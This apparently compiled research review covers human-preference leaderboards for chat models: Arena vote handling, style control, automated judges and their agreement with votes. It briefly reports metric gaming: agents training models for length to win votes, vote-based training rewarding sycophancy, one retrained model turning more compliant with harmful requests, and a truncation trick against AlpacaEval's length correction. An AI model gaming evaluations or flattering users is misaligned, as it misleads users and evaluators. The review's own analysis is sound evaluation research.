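- A language model studied known choices and proposed reasons for them, such as whether an answer named its sources. When Prolific scored these features without revealing the winner, they made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew the outcome.

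*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Arena's own reward model, which scores answers. Arena had trained it on more than five million preference pairs, about a hundred times as many votes as Prolific had. The model picked the winner of decisive Arena votes between 71.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on the subject, so the 66% figure is not a general limit on predicting votes. The two results are not directly comparable, because *DualEval*'s test samples were small and a filter had selected the prompts.

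Prolific's method of pairing models may also have made its votes harder to predict. In the study Petrova and colleagues describe, software favoured pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, because votes on those pairs add the most information about the ranking. A predictor will be less accurate on a sample with many close contests than on one in which strong models often meet weak ones. A predictor that is often wrong about single votes may still rank models well.

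### Does 65% of the variance explain 66% accuracy?

Prolific offers an explanation for the limit. It ran a factor analysis, which looks for common influences behind several measurements, on participants' answers to the five questions. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and Prolific interprets it as a general impression of which model was better. Prolific suggests that this factor's share of the variance is a natural ceiling on accuracy, and says the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

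The similarity between the two percentages is probably a coincidence, because they measure different things. If A and B win equally often and the predictor picks them equally often, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1 between predicted and actual votes. An accuracy of 66% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, which means the predictions account for about 10% of the variance in the votes (0.32 squared). To account for 65%, they would need a correlation of 0.81, or an accuracy of about 90%.

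The factor's share also depends on the number of questions. If k ratings all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the share of variance that the main factor accounts for is

[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With five ratings, a share of 65% implies a ρ of about 0.56. If Prolific had asked only two of these questions, the share would have been 78% for the same conversations and overall votes. The factor analysis suggests that people hardly separate the aspects of quality, but how closely a person's ratings agree does not determine how well software can predict them from the conversation.

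### How often people agree with themselves

People's inconsistency limits how accurately their preferences can be predicted. If someone would choose differently on another day, no predictor can be right about both choices. Researchers usually measure this inconsistency with a test–retest study, in which the same people judge the same answers twice. Prolific had not run one by June 2026, though it plans to, and it acknowledges that it cannot yet distinguish inconsistency from real preferences that its methods miss.

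*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 78%, and it should be wider still because only ten people took part.

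Agreement of 68% does not mean that the best possible predictor is right 68% of the time. Suppose that in every comparison a person picks the answer they usually prefer with probability p. The chance of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so a predictor that always chose the person's usual preference would be right 80% of the time. But if some choices are stable and the rest are random, the predictor would be right only 68% of the time at the same level of self-agreement. The ceiling would therefore be between 68% and 80%, or higher if some people changed their answer to a tie instead of reversing it. If HUMAINE's raters are similar, Prolific's 66% could be close to the maximum or well below it.

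People's scores on rating scales can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 cases in which the same person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers argue that people sometimes give a rating without having any real preference, as they do in opinion surveys. They also found that raters' demographics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in ratings of harmful prompts.

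### Demographic groups

HUMAINE's two publications seem to disagree about how much demographics affect people's judgments. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. However, the June report says that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

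The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it refers to how much participants write in optional comments, not which model they prefer. Prolific's prediction experiments provide better evidence. In them, information about the rater did not help predict the winner. Prolific also sorted votes by how well the ratings of separate aspects matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all aspects favoured the winner. In 41%, some aspects favoured the winner and the others were tied, and in 17%, at least one aspect favoured the loser. These patterns were almost unrelated to demographics, with an association of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

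A difference between groups that barely helps predict individual votes can still considerably change how each group ranks models. Suppose two equally large groups compare a model with an average rival, and the model wins 53% of the votes in one group and 47% in the other. Group membership then accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in votes, so it is nearly useless for predicting one person's choice. But on the usual rating scale, the model's ratings in the two groups differ by about 42 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's list in November.

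Prolific reports similar differences between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain. A company with mainly older or mainly British customers should therefore check the ranking for that group.

Prolific also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use the winning model again. The average was 4.52 when nearly every aspect favoured the winner and 4.27 when at least one favoured the loser. This difference is modest, but it doesn't affect a ranking by wins.

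### Flattery and reasoning

Prolific also examined which features of an answer are associated with winning. An automated judge scored the conversations on how well the answers achieved the user's goal, on sycophancy (flattery or agreement that the facts do not justify), and on length. The table gives the odds ratio of winning for a one-standard-deviation advantage on each feature. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is associated with more wins. The third column adjusts for the overall strength of the two models, and the last gives the chance of winning that the adjusted ratio implies in an otherwise even contest.

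| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength | Chance of winning an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Greater length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Sycophancy appears much less important after the adjustment. About 60% of the original association disappears on the log-odds scale, and Prolific attributes that part to differences between AI models, not between answers. An advantage remains, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio from 1.10 to 1.15, but it would barely affect a ranking. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Training is a bigger concern, because a developer who rewards a model for winning votes also rewards it for flattery. If all developers do this, every model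 could become more flattering without any change in the ranking.

Participants also slightly favoured unjustified confidence. Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence won a little less often (odds ratio 0.91). All these results depend on the automated judge's scores, and an answer that scores high for flattery may also have other qualities that people like.

Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, get top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but rank in the bottom half for preference. It says people find these models careful but clinical, and prefer more engaging answers. The report gives no figures for this comparison and does not list the models it includes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, ranks first for preference among the same 51 models, so reasoning alone cannot explain the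 low rankings.

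## What public votes show, and what sways them

Arenas collect votes from people who came to use a chatbot, so they don't have to recruit raters. The largest began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its visitors ask their own questions and cast far more votes than most studies could pay for. But the operator knows little about its visitors, and they may choose an answer for its length or layout.

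### How Arena collects and counts votes

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows visitors the models' names immediately after they vote, and it counts only votes cast before the names appear. It then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who chose to talk to one particular model. It turns 10% of these sessions into a comparison between two randomly drawn models. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than in ordinary comparisons. Arena found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation, and it corrects the ratings for both biases.

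Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. In July 2025 it was removing about 10% because their prompts were very common repeats, and up to 4% because the visitor had tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose votes look arbitrary. Some models appear in many more comparisons than others, so Arena gives less weight to votes on those models. This makes the ranking less dependent on how often the site shows each model, but it widens the margins of error.

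A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter Arena's ranking. With that many votes against equally strong opponents, its rating has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, too wide to separate most of the leading models. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the margins of error allow.

### How style control works

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to separate the effects of style and substance. It counts four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The chance of winning then depends on these features as well as on the ratings R:

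P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))
u = ln 10 × (R_A − R_B)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature. It is the relative difference, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), divided by its standard deviation across all comparisons, which puts the four features on the same scale. For example, if answer A has 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and answer B has 100, the relative difference is 0.5 before that division. The coefficients γ show how strongly each feature is related to winning and are estimated together with the ratings.

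In 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the other three features were between 0.019 and 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had 1.28 times the odds of winning (e^0.249). If the two were otherwise evenly matched, the longer answer would win 56% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points.

The calculation can separate style from strength only because a model's style varies between answers. If every model had a constant style value c, z would always be c_A − c_B. Increasing γ and reducing each model's rating in proportion to its c would then leave every prediction unchanged, so the votes could not determine γ. The estimate of γ comes from comparisons in which models write more or less than usual, and style control then applies it to lasting differences in style between models. If a model writes more when it knows more about a subject,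 γ will include some of the benefit of that knowledge.

The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

### Ten models trained from the same base

Most comparisons of benchmarks with votes mix models of different sizes and ages. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having ten AI agents each train the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. Each agent ran on a different commercial or open model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3, and chose its own data and methods. It had six days, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for calls to its own model.

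Huang and colleagues ran the assistants on 20 benchmarks and summarised the results as progress towards NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA had made from the same base:

progress on a benchmark = 100 × (model − base) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base)

A model's overall progress is its median on the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct clearly beat the base model. The votes came from visitors to a language-model conference in San Francisco and from people online. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks that voters had taken enough time to read the answers. The ratings use the 795 of those 1,291 votes that came from conversations without web search.

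The model trained by GPT-6 Astra came first among the ten on both measures, with 76% progress and a style-controlled rating of 1,095, just above NVIDIA Instruct's 1,094. The table shows how the ten models' rankings on various measures correlated with their ranking by votes without style control.

| Measure | What it tests | Spearman correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, graded by an automated judge | 0.95 |
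| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, graded by an automated judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| Median answer length in the arena | – | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| Overall progress | Median of 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the two for mathematics. The 95% interval for overall progress runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so benchmarks and votes were related, but it is unclear how closely. WildBench's interval is roughly 0.8 to 0.99, which is strong evidence of a correlation even though WildBench was the best of 20 benchmarks.

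Answer length predicted the votes about as well as the median of 12 benchmarks did. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These percentages overstate the effect of length, because the better models also tended to write more. In the style-controlled fit, which adjusts for model strength and formatting, the coefficient for length was 0.17, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37. List items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had clearer effects.

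WildBench's published scores correlate at 0.88 with the style-controlled voter ratings. Style control should have greatly reduced the correlation if it came mainly from a bias toward long, formatted answers shared by voters and the automated judge, so that bias explains little of the agreement.

The weak result for AIME depends heavily on one model. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its assistant on long chains of reasoning, and that assistant scored 66.7% on AIME, while none of the other nine models scored above 20%. Voters ranked it ninth of ten. Without it, AIME's correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.45, which is still not significant with nine models. The assistant also could not use its ability in the arena, because its correct AIME answers needed a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning and the arena allowed 2,048 per answer. In 8.6% of its arena answers, reasoning used up the limit and the site had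 to ask for a final answer. AIME and HMMT were also too hard to separate most of the other models. On HMMT, eight of the ten scored below 10%.

Some benchmark scores partly measured whether a model followed the required answer format. GPQA requires a last line of the form "Answer: X", which people voting in the arena had no reason to care about. The model trained by Step 5 Preview left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, although random guessing among four options would give 25%.

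### When the agents trained on votes

In a second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues then reran the benchmarks and opened a new arena, with NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference.

The correlation between overall progress and the style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30. With only ten models, that fall is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The ten ratings also spanned 132 points instead of 208, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. WildBench's correlation was still 0.79.

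Changes in progress and changes in rating had a correlation of −0.19. This is the more relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether a better benchmark score will make a model more popular, but its interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5. Two cases show how the measures can separate:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model had been the least popular, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. After retraining, its median was 508 tokens. It gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA Instruct and 4 points of benchmark progress.
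- MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of progress, largely because it stopped ending its answers in the format that the scoring software reads. It also became more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. This is weak evidence that training on votes helped, because NVIDIA Instruct's first rating had an interval from 990 to 1,200, and any error in that rating shifts all ten gaps in the same direction. The agents also had extra time and computing power, which could have improved the models without the votes.

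The agents learned about voters' tastes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. But Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, and GPT-6 Astra's kept its place after its median answer fell from 519 to 305 tokens.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary

A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations with 116 models. They looked only at the text the user could see when voting, and measured its formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary (the share of different words in each stretch of 50).

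Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable relationships with winning. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when the researchers considered bold text alone, 19% higher when they included other formatting, and 11% higher when they also included length and language. With all features included, the increase for varied vocabulary was 16.8%. In an otherwise even contest, a response with 11% higher odds would win about 53% of votes, and one with 16.8% higher odds about 54%.

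The estimates shrink because longer answers also tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so the data cannot show how much each feature contributes. The effect of varied vocabulary is easier to isolate because it is almost unrelated to length, but it may partly reflect technical terms or more specific content.

Bold text influenced voters less in longer conversations. It raised a model's odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had written one message, and by 3.1% when the user had written more than one. The effect of varied vocabulary fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen a model follow instructions over several turns may rely less on appearance. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations could differ in other ways.

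Small advantages in each vote led to large changes in rank because many models had similar ratings. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th. Yet the ratings before and after formatting control had a correlation of 0.985, and only 5.3% of votes were between models whose order was reversed by that control.

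If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with benchmarks that ignore presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with seven such benchmarks. The table shows each benchmark's Spearman correlation with three versions of the Compar:IA ranking.

| Benchmark | Models | No control | Formatting control | Control for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
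| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Formatting control slightly lowered the correlation in all seven cases. The benchmarks share many models, so the results are not independent, and none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The study therefore gives no evidence that style control brings votes closer to capability, but it cannot rule out a small improvement. It also omits some of the most interesting cases, including GPT-5.3, which style control moved from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's live ranking in July, because the researchers could not match them to scores on the Epoch index.

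The first row also measures how well benchmarks and votes agree. With 38 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.5 to 0.85, much narrower than in RSI Arena. But unlike those in RSI Arena, these models differ in size and age, so general progress could account for much of the correlation.

### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Style control is easiest to justify if presentation influences voters independently of content. A developer can add bold text to every answer without making any of them more accurate, and a ranking that rewards bold text encourages this. One of the agents in RSI Arena responded to votes similarly, by training its model to write more.

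But presentation can also make an answer better. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings and bold text help readers find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such cues helped people learn from teaching materials. In their own data, bold text was most strongly related to winning when users asked for advice or summaries, and had no clear relationship to winning for translations, where emphasis has little use. This pattern fits the idea that voters reward formatting where it helps them, but it is only suggestive because the requests were sorted into task types by keyword.

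In RSI Arena, DeepSeek's retrained model gained 305 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct without style control and 172 with it. Before retraining, its answers were often too short to be useful, so some of the 133 points that style control removed may have reflected a real improvement.

Votes alone cannot show how much of the effect of style is bias. An arena could isolate the effect of formatting by showing randomly chosen visitors the same content with different formatting. This would not work for length, because a longer answer usually has different content.

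If a buyer's customers will see the model's answers as they are, the ranking without style control is closer to what those customers will experience. The style-controlled ranking better suits a company that sets its own rules for length and layout, because those rules will remove many of the differences in style. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings.

### Selective testing and unequal access to data

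A more serious objection is that large developers can use the arena itself to prepare for its ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many versions, publish the one with the best score and keep the others secret. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the arena.

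Choosing the highest-scoring of several model variants inflates the rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 identical variants receives 3,000 votes. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, so the developer gains around 13 points by luck. Another 3,000 votes after release would halve that gain, and with enough new votes it would nearly disappear.

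LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and rejects a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of more than 100. LMArena also disputes an experiment in which identical models scored 1,069 and 1,054, because the scores were within each other's margins of error. LMArena is right about the margins, but a developer who chooses the highest score benefits from this error. A gain of 11 to 13 points reflects a small difference in votes, but it can move a model several places near the top of the leaderboard.

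LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But the variant that wins the most votes may win because voters like its style. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first replies did not address the incentive to choose the best of many secret scores.

The two sides also disagreed about access to data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models that developers release with fewer details, which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

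Singh and colleagues trained a model on different data mixtures to test whether arena data help. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an automated judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. The objection is fair, but Arena-Hard has a correlation of 0.85 with votes in RSI Arena, so some gain is plausible.

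Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Such removals can make ratings less reliable, because a retired model's rating depends on old prompts and opponents.

Arena has since changed several of its practices. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It also weights votes, so showing some models more often should no longer bias the scores. This does not equalise access to data, because a model that appears more often still produces more conversations. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave new and leading models as examples of those the company might show more often. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops these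 examples but still allows exceptions to equal treatment.

Arena has not adopted the paper's most important recommendation, to publish every score. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena privately sends the developers the results and conversations. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena sets no fixed limit. Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, so it has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive.

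### Rankings for individual users

Even a perfectly fair ranking averages many people's tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an early set of Chatbot Arena data. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings. The researchers conclude that overall rankings mislead most users.

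But each person supplied few votes. The average was about 59, spread over 20 models, which gives about six votes per model. A rating based on six votes has a standard error of at least 140 points. Suppose the true ratings of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 120 points, and one user's preferences match the overall ranking exactly. The expected correlation between that user's measured ratings and the true ones is

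√[120² / (120² + 142²)] = 0.65

For someone with only 25 votes, it is about 0.48. The observed average of 0.43 is only a little lower, so noise could explain most of the apparent disagreement. The exact figures depend on the assumed spread of the models, but six votes per model are too few for a reliable ranking under any reasonable spread.

The Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 is harder to interpret. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual taste better, while Elo smooths each person's ratings towards the overall ranking. But they calculated each person's Elo ratings from that person's votes alone and started every model at the same value, which pulls the ratings towards equality rather than towards the overall ranking. If people's preferences had nothing to do with the overall ranking, Elo would also have given a correlation near zero.

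The low figure therefore probably comes from the calculation. The Bradley–Terry method gives no finite rating to a model that has won or lost all its votes, which often happens when each model has only a few. The method also can't compare two groups of models if no vote connects them. In both cases, the results depend on how the software handles the problem.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted each person's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, the average error was 35% lower than when predicting the same ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the predictor's design using the same 18, so the result looks better than it would on new users.

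People may well differ in which models suit them, and someone who mainly writes code has good reason to want a different ranking from someone who writes fiction. To test this, researchers could split each person's votes in half and calculate a ranking from each half. If the ranking from one half predicted the votes in the other better than the overall ranking did, that would be evidence of stable personal taste. The test would need many more than 59 votes per person, or far fewer models.

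## Automated judges as a substitute for human raters

An automated judge can compare answers to open questions, such as requests for advice or a short story, much more cheaply than human raters can. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that testing one model on Arena-Hard, their benchmark scored by an automated judge, cost $20. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) estimated in *MixEval* that collecting the human votes to rate one model on Chatbot Arena would cost about $2,900 at five cents each.

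*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced an early example, MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer. GPT-4's judgements matched those of 58 human experts more than 80% of the time, according to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the data. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls this comparable to the agreement between human annotators. These figures measure agreement on individual answers, but later benchmarks were mainly designed to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking of models.

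### From prompts to a ranking

Arena-Hard produces a ranking in five steps:

1. Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, each prompt had. The researchers then drew 500 prompts from those with high counts.
2. The model under test answers every prompt, and so does a reference model, an early version of GPT-4.
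3. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution and then compares the two answers on a five-point scale.
4. The judge repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. If it favours whichever answer comes first, the two models benefit equally.
5. A Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the reference model, and the benchmark ranks models by that rate. Repeatedly resampling the verdicts gives a margin of error.

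The choice of prompts strongly affects how well an automated judge's ranking of models matches human preference, because many ordinary prompts are too simple or vague to show which model is better. Li and colleagues also built two sets of 250 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, choosing one set by quality and the other at random. The ranking from the quality-selected set had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.46 for the random set.

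WildBench, by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), gives the judge more guidance. Each of its 1,024 tasks, also from WildChat, has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for. The judge compares each answer with those of three reference models of different strengths. A model earns 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie, and loses the same amounts if its answer is worse. To limit the advantage of long answers, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. In a cheaper version, which costs about $5 per model, the judge uses the checklist to score each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

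### Correcting for length by regression

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than one from a reference model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the result is easily changed by length, as GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

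To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, reference model b and instruction x, it predicts

P(m wins on x) = logistic[θₘ − θ_b + φₘ tanh(d/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the θ terms are again the general strengths of the two models. The variable d is the difference in length between their answers, and σ is the standard deviation of d. The coefficient φₘ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on model m. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has little effect. The term γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect each model differently.

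The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with d set to zero:

win rate = 100 × average of logistic[θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The length correction estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones.

But the length correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the shortened answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φₘ reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, which was still higher than the uncorrected one.

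### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The table gives each benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking in 2024. The intervals are approximate and use Fisher's method.

| Benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 20 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | 0.93 | 0.83–0.97 |
| WildBench, pairwise version | 14 | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 38 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.99 |

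These figures come from different sets of models and different versions of the arena's ranking, so they don't show which benchmark is best. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a lower correlation in other researchers' tests, at 0.92 in both Li and colleagues' test of 20 models and Lin and colleagues' test of 14. Dubois and colleagues compared several length corrections partly by their agreement with the arena, and the one they chose had the highest agreement, which may have slightly inflated the 0.98 correlation.

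Lin and colleagues also tried several length limits for WildBench's tie rule and chose 500 characters because it gave the highest correlation with human judgements. However, on the 14 models, the rule barely changed the Pearson correlation, which was 0.976 with it and 0.973 without it. WildBench's best-known figure, a Pearson correlation of 0.98, is for only the top six models and has an interval from about 0.86 to nearly 1.

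The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper reports 98.6% for Arena-Hard instead of 93.2%. The higher figure comes from applying style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes, and from using only votes on difficult English prompts. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena's own visitors, which raises both figures. A company whose customers ask different questions will probably see weaker agreement.

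The choice of judge mattered more than these adjustments. On the same prompts and models, the correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Li and colleagues reached 0.97 by combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these two judges had already agreed best with the ranking used to measure the correlation.

A benchmark can correlate highly with human preference and still have large margins of error. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had similar correlations, but Arena-Hard separated 87% of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 23% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard would therefore be much more useful to a developer comparing two versions of one model.

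A better test uses models newer than the benchmarks. The ten assistants in *RSI Arena*, the 2026 study by Huang and colleagues discussed in the previous section, meet this condition, and their ranking by votes still correlated at 0.95 with WildBench and 0.85 with Arena-Hard.

### MixEval, a contrast without open-ended judging

MixEval is designed to predict arena rankings from questions with known answers. Ni and colleagues trained a language model to find real users' questions in an archive of web pages, and it found about two million. They used embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, to match each question with the most similar item from 18 existing benchmarks. This produced a set of 4,000 items whose topics resemble what people ask online. A language model helps with scoring, but only by comparing answers with a key.

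They also made a harder set of 1,000 items. Each item's difficulty is the sum of the accuracies of the models that got it wrong:

difficultyᵢ = Σⱼ accuracyⱼ × wrongᵢⱼ

Here wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if model j missed item i and 0 otherwise, and a strong model's mistake counts for more than a weak model's. Harder items are more likely to be selected, but there is a limit on how far the mix of topics can differ from the full set's.

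The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.93 for the full set and 0.96 for the hard set. Ni and colleagues list arena ratings for 34 models, ranging from 927 to 1,287 points. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, but the hard set's correlation is still 0.92 among the ten models with the highest arena ratings.

Neither the matching nor the difficulty formula uses arena votes. Matching individual items did better than drawing random items from each benchmark in the same proportions, so both the choice of items and the mix of benchmarks contributed to the improvement.

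MixEval's results make the judges' high correlations less impressive. If questions with fixed answers can reproduce most of the arena's ranking, then much of that ranking reflects general ability, which many broad tests can measure. A judge can therefore match the ranking without sharing voters' opinions about tone or helpfulness.

### How a poor judge can rank models well

Suppose a judge picks the answer that users prefer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. If a model's true win rate against the reference model is w, the judge will report

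reported win rate = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

If the judge picks the answer users prefer 65% of the time (a = 0.65), a model that users prefer 60% of the time gets a reported win rate of 53%, and one they prefer 50% of the time gets 50%. The order is still correct, but the gap is smaller and takes more prompts to detect. Showing that the better model's win rate is above 50% takes about 1,070 prompts with this judge and fewer than 100 with a perfect one.

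This works only if the judge's errors are the same for all models. If the judge also adds four points to the second model's win rate because the same company made the judge and that model, the second model leads by 54% to 53%. Using more prompts will then only make the wrong order look more certain.

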